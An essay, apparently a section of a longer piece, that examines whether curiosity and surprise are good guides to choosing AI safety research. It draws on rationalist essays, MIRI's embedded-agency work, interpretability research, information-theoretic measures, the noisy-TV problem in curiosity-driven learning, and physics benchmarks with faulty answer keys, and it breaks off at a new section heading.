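# Curiosity as a guide to missing understanding in AI safety research

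## The argument for following curiosity

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do not cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. The field has far more open questions than people to work on them, and many of the questions concern systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to choose what to study with little experience to go on. They can start from a harm and reason backwards to the research that would prevent it, or they can follow their curiosity. Some rationalists, members of a community that grew up around online essays on clear thinking, defend the second approach, as do some researchers who study the insides of neural networks. They hold that surprise, confusion and curiosity tend to arise where understanding is missing, so a researcher who follows these feelings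 will tend to find what the field does not yet know.

Ordinary speech does not clearly distinguish curiosity, surprise and confusion. Curiosity here means the felt desire to learn the answer to a question. *The limits of curiosity* (Chen, Twomey and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition from psychology, an intrinsic desire to acquire information and to explore. This desire is different from the decision to act on it, since a researcher can be curious about a question and leave it alone, or work for years on one that never interested them. Surprise is the reaction to an observation that one's beliefs made improbable. Confusion is the sense that one's beliefs do not fit together, or do not fit the facts, and it can come from thinking alone.

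### Confusion as a clue

Much of the rationalist view goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's short 2007 essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, which more than a hundred later posts and comments cite. It describes a conversation in an internet chat room. Someone said that a friend had sudden chest pains and called an ambulance, but the paramedics said it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. The person asked what the friend should do.

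The story puzzled Yudkowsky. He had read that ambulance crews in New York always had to take even homeless people who called only to get somewhere warm, because the company could be sued if they refused. That didn't fit with a crew leaving someone who had chest pains. But he also remembered that doctors had several times stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and they had always been right. So he told the chat room that if the paramedics thought it was nothing, it must be nothing. This explained the story, though it felt a little forced. Later the first man said that his friend had made the whole thing up.

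Yudkowsky's lesson is about the feeling that an explanation is forced. He had everything he needed to doubt the report and noticed that something was off, but he explained it away. He concluded that a rationalist's strength is the ability "to be more confused by fiction than by reality". A useful model, meaning a person's working picture of some part of the world, rules things out. Someone who can explain any story equally well, true or false, has a model that rules nothing out, and so knows nothing. When an explanation feels forced, the person is trying to explain something their model rules out.

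In this case, Yudkowsky's model was right. Paramedics do not behave the way the story described, and these paramedics had not. The warning he wishes his mind had given him allows for this possibility: "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong." His confusion was good evidence that the model and the story conflicted, but it did not show which one to give up.

Researchers who use curiosity or surprise as a signal treat the feeling as evidence that they are missing some understanding. The signal can err in two ways. A false alarm occurs when a researcher feels curious or surprised but is not missing any understanding that matters. A miss occurs when an important gap in understanding arouses neither feeling. How far to trust the signal depends on how often each error happens and how common important gaps are.

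Suppose a researcher looks over 100 open questions, 10 of which conceal a gap that matters, and feels curious about 8 of those 10 and about 24 of the other 90. A question picked at random has a 10% chance of being important, while one picked from the 32 that arouse curiosity has a 25% chance. Curiosity is useful here, even though three out of four of the questions it favours are false alarms. But the researcher isn't curious about the other two important questions, and one of them could conceal the flaw that ends in disaster.

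Yudkowsky's story gives neither error rate. It is one case, picked because the hunch turned out to be right. A reader commenting under the essay pointed out that people remember the ignored hunches that proved correct far better than the many that came to nothing. The story does show that a person can have a useful feeling of confusion and dismiss it.

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Meditation on Curiosity*, partly connects doubting a report to choosing a subject of research. It compares two ways of examining one's own beliefs. People who do it out of duty consider an objection, find a counterargument, repeat this a few times and stop when they feel they have done their duty, usually with their old plans intact. People who are really curious drift towards the inquiries "most promising of producing shifts in belief", or towards those least like anything they have tried. They do not mind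 which way their beliefs shift. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim should be as ready to drop to 69% as to rise to 71%.

The claim is that duty keeps people working on familiar ground, while curiosity leads them to questions where their beliefs are likely to change. This seems right as far as it goes, but a belief can change a lot without improving any decision, and there are separate formal measures for how much a belief changes and how much an answer is worth. Elsewhere, in a list of twelve virtues that puts curiosity first, Yudkowsky adds that curiosity requires both ignorance and the wish to be rid of it, so people who believe they already know the answer will not feel it. This is meant as a warning against complacency, but it also implies that people who are wrong and sure of themselves will feel no curiosity about what they are missing.

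### The curiosity lens

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which turned the habit of noticing confusion into a research programme. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the programme's aim "deconfusion", roughly the ability to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. Soares gives the example of a ten-year-old who hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity and asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. According to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused about infinity. Later mathematicians developed better concepts, which any student can now learn.

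Soares applied the same test to AI. If pressed to say what he meant by "optimization", or by "aiming" a powerful system at a task, he would have to take care not to talk nonsense. He took this as a sign that he was still confused, and inferred that the concepts themselves were not good enough to build on. He also wanted MIRI's researchers to work on "whatever research directions they find most compelling" and to worry less about persuading a wide audience. He acknowledged that MIRI had mostly abstract arguments, and few demonstrations, to show that the work reduced confusion, and that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when its staff got excited about their results.

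MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, also from 2018, is the closest this group comes to a direct defence of curiosity. It concludes a series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski about embedded agents, which are part of the world they have to reason about. An embedded agent is smaller than that world, has no sharp boundary with it, and must reason about itself as well. Standard theories of rational choice mostly assume an agent that stands outside its environment. The narrator introduces an embedded agent named Emmy and admits to not understanding how she evaluates her options, models the world, models herself or breaks problems into parts.

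Researchers had usually justified work on such puzzles by pointing to the risk from AI. The series instead presents them as puzzles, and its conclusion explains why. Garrabrant and Demski did not have a particular disaster in mind for any of the problems, although a reader who sees a research problem as an "instrumental strategy" may be tempted to look for one. They were not picturing a future system that goes wrong by being "too Bayesian", and certainly not one written in second-order logic. Their more general worry was that the basic concepts people use to think about agency do not carry over to agents that are part of their world, so the concepts are probably wrong. Developers who still have the wrong concepts when they build something powerful will be in a bad position. The mistake may well survive until then, because it is possible to build a mind without understanding it, as evolution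 did.

They turn to curiosity only after this, and they make a limited claim for it. They favour this research ultimately because they want confidence in the behaviour of future AI systems, and they say that "intellectual curiosity isn't the ultimate reason". But they think curiosity has "some practical advantages" and recommend it "at times". A curious researcher looks for the sources of confusion, which they describe as blank spots in the map and flaws in the lens, and so rechecks assumptions that everyone had stopped checking. They see this as a psychological counterweight to asking only about practical impact, which leaves a researcher more tempted to lean on whatever shaky premises are at hand so that early thinking can reach something solid.

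This is a plausible remark about how researchers behave, but the essay supports it only with first-hand experience. It presents curiosity as a counterweight that corrects a plan, and nothing in it suggests that a researcher could do without the plan. One sentence goes beyond temperament and treats one person's confusion as a sign of the state of a whole field. In it, the narrator writes that embedded agency is a central place "where I feel confused", and a place where future researchers risk running into confusion too.

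### Neural networks as organisms

Interpretability researchers, who explain a trained AI system's behaviour by studying its internal workings, came to a similar view in a different way. Most such systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, so nobody writes down the steps by which a network recognises a dog or translates a sentence. Chris Olah, who led interpretability work at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic, explained the appeal in the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do these things, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it.

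In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned that attitude into a research standard. Interpretability researchers had not agreed on how to tell good work from bad. Some wanted benchmarks, which are fixed tests for scoring methods, and others wanted studies of whether the methods helped human users. *Zoom In* proposed a third standard, taken from natural science. Researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism, making claims that could turn out false and asking whether they are true before asking whether they are useful. A claim about a small group of connected neurons meets this standard if it correctly predicts what will change when someone edits the connections.

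Researchers studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, found neurons that made no sense to them at first. The neurons responded to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the image and coarse, smooth texture on the other, which is a sensible way to find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Nobody on the team had thought to look for such neurons, and a search guided by a list of expected features would probably have missed them. This is a good example of confusion leading to a discovery, but we can learn little about safety from it, because no one was worried about how InceptionV1 found edges.

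Olah did have safety in mind. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Olah called "pretty accurate" in a comment, lists four hopes: that developers could audit a system for dangerous habits before releasing it, design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, give a system feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, and perhaps use networks as microscopes, to see what they have learned about the world without letting them act. Olah wanted a machine-learning field that put understanding first, with a large part of it cataloguing what networks contain. In the interview, he said he preferred to look before theorising because he had so often turned out to be wrong about safety that he distrusted attempts to work out the nature of the problem in advance.

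That is close to MIRI's point about shaky premises. If the current picture of the danger is probably wrong, research guided by it is probably misdirected too, and there is some reason to study whatever is plainly not understood. But the two groups made nearly opposite bets. Soares thought that systems built on the principles of 2018 would stay too opaque to make safe, and wanted new foundations. Olah thought that with enough work people could read such systems almost like computer code. Both groups were working on what puzzled them, and the strength of their curiosity did not help determine which had picked the better problem.

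### Five premises and two conclusions

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together from what they do say, it has five premises:

1. Surprise marks a fault in one's model of the world.
2. Curiosity responds to such faults.
3. What the curious person lacks, the field lacks.
4. The gaps that matter make themselves felt.
5. Filling the gaps found in this way serves the goal, which here is safe AI.

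The first is Yudkowsky's lesson, applied to confusion as well as surprise. His own story shows that it needs care, because the report itself may be wrong. The second has some backing in psychology. According to a review in *Piquing Curiosity*, Malone argued that one of curiosity's main purposes is to signal a gap in what a person knows and a chance to fill it. The second fails to the extent that people are also curious for other reasons. The third is the step from "I feel confused" to "future researchers will be confused", which is false whenever the answer is already in a textbook or known to a nearby colleague.

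If any of these three premises fails, the result is a false alarm, where a researcher is curious about a question that leads to nothing the field needs. The fourth premise is that an important gap will sooner or later surprise or puzzle somebody. If it fails, researchers miss the gap. This premise is easy to overlook because people can list the questions that made them curious but not the ones that didn't. The fifth premise links understanding to safety. It is needed because a gap can be real, new to the whole field and deeply puzzling, yet have no bearing on whether an AI system does harm. Olah tries to support this premise for interpretability with his four hopes, and MIRI tries to support it for the theory of agency with its remarks about developers with bad concepts.

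How much of this has to be true depends on what one wants to conclude. The weak conclusion is that curiosity is some evidence about where to work. It only requires the premises about false alarms and usefulness to hold more often than they would for a question picked at random, as in the example of the 100 questions. The fourth premise can fail quite badly, because a signal that misses many cases can still be informative when it occurs, like a smoke alarm that misses a third of all fires.

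The strong conclusion is that researchers should let curiosity choose their questions. If they all did, nobody would work on the gaps that interest no one, so curiosity's misses count fully against this conclusion. The conclusion also needs a comparison with other ways of choosing, which the five premises do not contain, since curiosity could be good evidence and still do worse than one of them. One close alternative is to follow up surprises without relying on the feeling of curiosity. The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates curiosity as a pleasure, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave to humans, and the useful behaviour that the drive produces, which is noticing surprises and staying with them until they make sense. The essay is about AI systems, which might show the behaviour without the drive, but the same applies to people. A research group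 could write down its predictions, list the ones that failed and assign somebody to each, whether or not anybody found them interesting. If that works as well as following curiosity, researchers still have reason to follow up surprises but much less reason to be led by the feeling.

Garrabrant and Demski hold something like the weak conclusion. Soares's advice to follow the most compelling directions is closer to the strong one, though he gave it to people MIRI had already selected for their research taste and concern about AI risk. Interpretability researchers still disagreed in 2025 about how much weight the feeling deserves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called for validating curiosity-driven projects on measurable tasks, and Bau (2025) responded in *In Defense of Curiosity*.

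## Surprise, information gain and the value of an answer

Statisticians and decision theorists have separate measures for how surprising an observation is, how informative an answer would be, and how useful that answer would be. Researchers can end up choosing completely different questions to work on depending on which measure they use. When arguing for following curiosity, it is easy to assume that a surprising observation will lead to an informative answer and that an informative answer will be useful.

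### Four measures

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a person's model gave to what they then observed:

surprisal = −log₂ p(observation)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Researchers use surprisal to score how unpredictable speech and music are, as *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* describes. The average surprisal over all possible outcomes is the entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain someone is.

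An improbable observation need not teach anybody anything. Someone who tosses a coin 20 times, knowing it to be fair, will see a sequence that had about one chance in a million, and will believe afterwards exactly what they believed before. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, therefore measured surprise by how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs. Their formula compares the probability of each hypothesis h before the observation x, written P(h), with its probability afterwards, written P(h | x), and sums over the hypotheses:

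Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | x) · log₂ [ P(h | x) / P(h) ]

They named the unit a "wow", which is the surprise of seeing a belief double in probability.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and someone tosses it once. Tails has a probability of one in four, so its surprisal is 2 bits. It also rules out the two-headed coin, which doubles the probability that the coin is fair, so the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit, or one wow. Heads has a surprisal of only 0.42 bits. It raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from one half to two thirds, a Bayesian surprise of 0.08 bits. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses surprisal as Bayesian surprise plus a term for how improbable the observation remains after the observer has updated. For tails that term is 1 bit, because a coin known to be fair still lands tails only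 half the time.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on human eye movements. Eight people watched clips of street scenes, video games and television, and 72% of their gaze shifts went to places on the screen that the formula scored as more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at at the same time. Their model tracked only simple features such as colour and motion, so the results are evidence about where people look, not about what scientists find interesting.

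Surprisal and Bayesian surprise both need an observation. A researcher choosing a question does not have the answer yet, and can only average over the answers that might come back. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that people should judge experiments by the average drop in entropy:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Expected information gain is the Bayesian surprise averaged over the possible answers. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists other equivalent readings, including the mutual information between the answer and what one wants to know. Tossing the doubtful coin once has an expected information gain of about 0.31 bits. If an answer is certain to settle a question, the expected gain is the question's current entropy, so a yes/no question can bring at most 1 bit, and only when the odds are even.

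Expected information gain leaves out what anyone would do with the answer. For that there is the value of information:

value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − average expected cost of the best choice once the answer is in

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) credits the idea of measuring an answer's value to Ronald Howard's work of 1966, while *Value of Information* (2017) traces the case of a perfectly reliable answer to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The value cannot be negative for someone who reasons well, since they can always ignore the answer. A less reliable study of the same question cannot be worth more than a perfectly reliable answer. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal where stock prices are going. Consulting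 the clairvoyant is worthwhile only if using the answer would bring in more than $100. However, people in the paper's experiments also paid for answers they could not use.

### A puzzle and a hidden fault

Suppose a safety researcher is trying to explain some odd behaviour in a network, and the two possible explanations are equally likely. The answer carries 1 bit of information, the most a yes/no answer can carry, but its value is 0 because nobody would do anything differently on learning which explanation is right.

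Question B is whether a system that is nearly ready for release has a hidden fault. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it does. Releasing a faulty system would cause a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units, while delaying the release would cause a loss of 20 but avoid the larger one. The answer provides about 0.29 bits of information. Without it, the developer would delay, because the expected loss is 50 from releasing (5% of 1,000) and 20 from delaying. With a perfect answer, the developer would delay only if there were a fault, which reduces the expected loss to 1 (5% of 20). The answer is therefore worth 19. The answer to question A provides more than three times as much information but is worth nothing.

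The numbers were chosen to make the rankings conflict, so the table shows what happens with other values. It varies the probability of a fault, first with a loss from delay of 20 and then with a loss of 500. The harm stays at 1,000.

| Chance of a fault | Information in the answer (bits) | Value if delay costs 20 | Value if delay costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 9.8 | 5 |
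| 2% | 0.14 | 19.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 19 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 16 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 | 250 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 4 | 100 |

When delay costs 20, information and value rise together until the chance of a fault reaches 2%, where the developer would be indifferent between releasing and delaying. From there to 50%, information keeps rising but value falls, because the answer becomes harder to predict while the case for delaying gets stronger. When delay costs 500, both columns peak at 50% and put the rows in the same order. The two possible mistakes are then equally bad, since releasing a faulty system costs 500 more than delaying it would have, and delaying a sound one wastes 500. So for yes/no questions with reliable answers, information gain ranks questions correctly if the two mistakes cost the same and every question has the same stakes. Safety questions often don't meet the first condition,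 because a missed fault can cost far more than a false alarm.

The value of the answer also depends on the size of the harm, but only up to a point. If the harm fell to 20, no more than the cost of a delay, the developer would never have a reason to delay and the answer would be worth nothing, though it would still carry 0.29 bits. If the harm rose to a million, the answer would still be worth only 19, because a developer who believes in a 5% chance of a fault delays anyway, and the answer can only save an unnecessary delay. The answer can save much more when the developer would otherwise have released the system. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1% when the evidence supports 5% would release it, and would calculate that a perfect answer is worth about 1, when it is really worth 49 to them. The calculated value of information depends on the beliefs used to calculate it, and is most wrong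 for people who are confident and mistaken.

Real studies also give unreliable answers. A test that flags 80% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones is worth 7.3 to the developer in question B, because a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 1% and makes release the better choice. A weaker test, which flags half the faulty systems and the same 10% of sound ones, is worth nothing, because the chance of a fault after a pass is still 2.8% and the developer delays whatever the result. The weaker test does carry some information, about 0.03 bits, while a test that faulty and sound systems pass equally often carries none.

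Question A has no bearing on any decision, but Tuisov (2026) proved in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the same clash can occur when both questions do. In his example, a program has to guess two hidden bits and has time to look up only one. The first bit is fair, meaning it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the penalty for guessing it wrong is small. The second is usually 0, and the penalty for guessing it wrong is large. A program that maximises information gain always looks up the fair bit, and Tuisov showed that the penalties can be set to make its share of the available value as small as one likes. For example, if the second bit is 1 only 5% of the time and the penalty for the fair bit is a thousandth of the penalty for the second, the program gets 1% of the available value.

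Tuisov also proved an upper limit on the value of an answer. If the worst possible loss is L and the answer carries I nats of information (one bit is about 0.69 nats), its value is at most L × √(I/2). The limit is loose. For question B it is about 315, while the true value is 19. Still, it means that an answer with almost no information cannot be worth much when the stakes are modest. This gives researchers a reason to drop questions whose answers they can already predict, but it doesn't show that informative answers matter. The reason for dropping predictable questions also weakens when L is enormous. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of a million, and a delay would cause a loss of 1,000. Finding out whether the fault exists provides about a hundredth of a bit and is worth 999.

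### The noisy television

Surprisal can mislead badly, as machine-learning researchers found when they tried to build curiosity into software. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Where rewards are rare, the agent may never find one, so designers add a bonus for exploring. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used surprisal as the bonus. The agent predicts what it will see after each action, and the worse the prediction, the larger the bonus. The idea is that predictions are worst where the agent has least experience.

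*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a model too simple or too poorly informed for the task, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Only lack of experience is a good reason to explore. If something is truly random, even an agent with a perfect model keeps making errors and earning a bonus equal to the entropy of the noise. A television showing static or a coin being flipped would therefore be an endless source of reward.

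Burda and colleagues tested agents with and without a curiosity bonus in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without the bonus never found the reward, while agents with it typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically. The agents sometimes still learned to reach the reward consistently in long enough runs, so the usual picture of an agent that stares at the screen forever is somewhat exaggerated, at least where there is another reward to find.

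Television static always has high surprisal, but to an observer who has worked out that it is random, it has no Bayesian surprise, and watching it has no expected information gain. Itti and Baldi made the same point about a shower of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps every low-level detector active but soon stops being surprising. AI researchers can face the same problem with chatbots, which usually pick their words partly at random. Any particular fifty-word reply was therefore very improbable beforehand, and someone trying to explain why it used one phrase rather than another might be studying only the effect of random sampling.

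The oldest fix is to reward learning progress, meaning errors that shrink over time, instead of the errors themselves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Static then earns no reward because nobody gets better at predicting it. But progress also stalls on problems that are merely hard, so an agent or a person who leaves as soon as improvement stops will give up on some questions that another month of work would have answered.

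Other repairs change what the agent has to predict. One limits predictions to the parts of the scene that the agent can affect, which excludes a television playing in the background. This fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then produce the random channels. In random network distillation, the agent learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network given the same scene, rather than future events. That output isn't random, so errors fall as scenes become familiar. Other methods estimate how much of the error is noise and discount it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) takes a similar approach, using what the agent learns after the event to separate noise from novelty.

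Researchers have not settled on how to reward curiosity in an agent. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes rewarding the cumulative improvement in the agent's predictions, and tests this against five earlier approaches on a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares show a fixed picture and the other half show new static on every visit. The test measures how well the agent ends up predicting the fixed pictures, since the static can't be learned. In *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, Nedergaard and Morales (2026) observe that designers have mostly chosen curiosity rewards by what worked and by loose analogies with human curiosity. They start from a few general requirements and narrow the choice to one family of formulas, which are based on how rarely the agent visits a state and differ only in one adjustable setting.

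Even a perfect fix would only steer the agent towards things it can learn. Question A is learnable, so an agent rewarded for learning progress would still work on it.

### When nobody knows what the answer is for

All this assumes that somebody can write down the decision, and often nobody can. Lindley meant his measure for experiments whose purpose, in words quoted by *Active Inference with People* (2026), "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A researcher studying how networks represent ideas cannot list the choices that people will face in ten years with a system that does not exist yet. Even when the decision is known, the calculation is awkward because, as *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) points out, the analyst has to put the value of the conclusion and the cost of the data into the same units,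 such as dollars. A made-up decision with made-up costs may be a worse guide than the number of bits gained.

There is also a mathematical argument for general knowledge. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) states his theorem that this is true exactly when the second experiment's data could be produced by adding noise to the first's. For example, a sharp photograph is at least as useful as a blurred copy of it for any purpose. If two such experiments take the same resources, a researcher should choose the first, even before knowing what decision it will inform.

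Blackwell's theorem does not help a researcher choose between photographs of different things, though, and the choice between A and B is of that kind. To rank them, a researcher needs to express uncertainty as a single number, and Iqbal and Rainforth stress that choosing which number to use also implicitly chooses a set of decisions. Entropy corresponds to the task of forecasting. As *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts, José Bernardo showed in 1979 that if the decision is which probabilities to report, and the reporter is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, then expected information gain equals the value of information. Tuisov proves the same equality.

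The entropy of a yes/no question is a weighted total of what a perfect answer is worth across a range of practical decisions. Take a decision about whether to delay because of a possible fault. Let the harm from a fault be 1, the harm from a delay be c, and the chance of a fault be p. A perfect answer is then worth the smaller of p(1 − c) and c(1 − p). Adding up this value over every c from 0 to 1, with weight 1/[c(1 − c)], gives exactly the entropy of the question in natural units. So a person who doesn't know how the two harms will compare, and whose uncertainty about c follows this weighting, should rank questions by information gain. The weighting favours decisions with lopsided stakes. A decision where delay does 2% as much harm as a fault gets about thirteen times the weight of one where it does half as much.

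This defence is valid, but only among questions that are about equally likely to matter and would matter about equally, because the sum gives every question the same harm. A researcher who knows that one question is about a disaster and another is about a quirk of image classifiers can't justify comparing them by bits alone. It also matters what the bits are about. An experiment can be very informative about what Bayesian statisticians call nuisance parameters, quantities that a model needs but that nobody wants to learn about for their own sake.

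Another condition is that whoever gets the answer uses it sensibly. Iqbal and Rainforth studied data that other people will act on, such as a drug trial that a regulator will judge by a fixed rule. They proved that more informative data can then lead to worse results. In Question B, for example, suppose the developer releases any system that passes its tests, and uses the weaker test, which flags half the faulty systems. The other half are released, and the expected loss is 27.4. With no test, the developer would have delayed, for a loss of 20. This could easily happen to safety researchers, because they don't control the rules that companies and governments use to act on their findings.

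The best argument for general research may be about timing. Tuisov distinguishes the value of a computation when one decides straight after it from its value when one can do more computations first. A step can be worth nothing in the short run and still be the only way to reach a valuable one. Question A may be like that. If the puzzle about the network leads to a method for finding hidden faults, then it was wrong to put its value at 0, because that ignored the later steps. The full calculation includes every later step and is usually impossible to carry out, so in practice people guess. People can also use this argument to justify almost any project, since almost anything might lead to something valuable.

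Machine learning offers some evidence that seeking novelty in general can substitute for pursuing a goal. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and simulations with curiosity as their only reward. In about 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the version of the curiosity reward, these agents scored more points than agents that acted at random. In *Super Mario Bros.* they got through several levels, and they found 11 when trained with more computing power. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, they could do worse than random agents.

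Burda and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how games are designed, so it may not hold elsewhere. Game designers arrange their worlds so that a player who keeps seeing new things is usually making progress. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks scores points and also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while losing the last life resets the screen to a pattern the agent knows well. Nobody has arranged AI safety research so that following what is interesting leads to the dangers. Researchers therefore have to connect novelty to usefulness themselves. Following Iqbal and Rainforth's method, they could list several decisions that people might plausibly face, then pick the study that does best on average across them, or whose worst case is least bad. This needs much less foresight than naming the one decision that matters.

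### Do people measure the wrong things?

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, claims that organisations are bad at choosing what to measure. *Missing Measurements*, a blog post, quotes his account. By 1999 he had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables, such as development cost or how quickly staff would adopt a new system. He calculated the information value of each variable and found that the great majority had a value of zero. The variables with high values were routinely ones the client had never measured, and those that clients spent the most time on usually had very low values. He called this pattern the measurement inversion. According to Analytics (2014), his firm had by then done more than 80 major analyses, in fields from pharmaceuticals to military logistics, with consistent results.

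It is plausible that most variables had zero value, because a variable has value only if learning it could change the decision, and a typical investment depends on a few things. But Hubbard's method may exaggerate how many have zero value. If he valued the variables one at a time, he would miss cases where two matter together. For example, a project might survive slow adoption or a cost overrun but not both. Each variable can then score zero alone, although knowing both would stop a bad investment.

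This evidence doesn't establish that managers choose badly what to measure. Hubbard's cases are organisations that hired him, probably because they had a difficult decision, and he both did the calculations and reported the pattern. The evidence includes no comparison with chance. If three variables out of 60 matter, someone choosing at random would pick one that doesn't matter 95% of the time. Measuring something also makes further measurement of it less valuable. A company that has tracked its system failures for years has little left to learn about them, even if the tracking was worthwhile. Some inversion would therefore appear even if managers had measured the right things in the right order. Showing that managers choose badly would require comparing what they measured with the value of information about each variable before measuring began, across organisations that had not asked for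 help.

Hubbard may still be right, and many people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise the pattern. His clients kept measuring what they already knew how to measure. Curiosity might have drawn them to variables they had never looked at, but they would still have needed another way to find out which of those could change the decision. Hubbard's remedy is to calculate the information values first. This is practical for an investment with 60 listed variables, but much less so for a research field that has yet to work out what its variables are.

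## When surprise means that a belief is wrong

The first premise of the argument for following curiosity is that surprise marks a fault in one's model of the world. Sometimes it does, but a surprising observation has at least three other possible explanations. Suppose a researcher expects an AI system to fail a test of hacking skill, and it passes. The researcher may have underestimated the system. The reported result may be wrong, perhaps because a bug in the scoring program counts blank answers as correct. The system may have passed by luck. Or the researcher may have read the wrong row of the results, or forgotten that a colleague gave this version extra training.

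### How much a surprise proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is wrong once a surprise has occurred:

P(wrong | surprise) = P(surprise | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(surprise)

Suppose 10% of a researcher's models are wrong, and the researcher feels surprise in 80% of cases when the model is wrong and 20% when it is right. Out of 1,000 cases, the 100 with a wrong model produce 80 surprises and the other 900 produce 180. So 80 of the 260 surprises, or about 31%, come from a wrong model. Surprise therefore raises the probability that the model is wrong from 10% to about 31%, but the model is still more likely to be right.

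The table keeps the two rates of surprise and changes only the share of models that are wrong to begin with.

| Share of models that are wrong | Chance of a wrong model after a surprise | Chance of a wrong model after no surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Researchers should usually attribute a surprise to a faulty model if half the models in their field are wrong, but look for another cause if their models have survived years of testing. Garrabrant and Demski think that the standard concepts of agency are probably wrong. If they are right, surprise is much better evidence of a faulty model in their field than in chemistry, for example.

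A second surprise is further evidence that the model is wrong if it is independent of the first. In the 10% case, it raises the chance of a wrong model from 31% to 64%. If the same faulty scoring program produced both surprises, the second adds no evidence.

### When the answer key is wrong

A test of AI systems on physics problems shows why base rates matter when an AI and an expert disagree. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They gave the problems to several AI systems and compared the final answers with those of the physicists who had contributed the problems. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have solved nearly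 90% of them. The team gave Astra the human solutions to the rest and asked it where it had gone wrong. Astra instead pointed out subtle errors in the human solutions. It had answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, so only one of the half-dozen or so mismatches was its own mistake.

When a student's answer differs from the answer key, teachers usually assume that the student is wrong. This assumption becomes less reliable as the student gets better. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that the student's errors are unrelated to the key's. If the student gets 60% of the problems right, about what leading AI models got in the preliminary results for these problems, the key alone is at fault in 13% of the mismatches. If the student gets 98% right, the key alone is at fault in 83% of them, because the student makes far fewer errors while the key's error rate stays the same.

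*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit by researchers at Yale University and elsewhere of six widely used physics tests, found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 250 answers that the tests had marked wrong, and The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that only 12 were real physics errors by the AI. Faults in the tests, such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference solutions, accounted for 63% of the audited cases. Grading mistakes were the main problem on two of the tests. Some leading systems had scored as low as 30%, and scores rose as high as 94% after the physicists corrected the flaws. Someone who had expected these systems to be good at physics would have been surprised by the original scores, but wrong to change their mind.

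Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. In cases like these, neither side has made a mistake in physics, and the surprise comes from an ambiguous question.

### Surprising results that do not replicate

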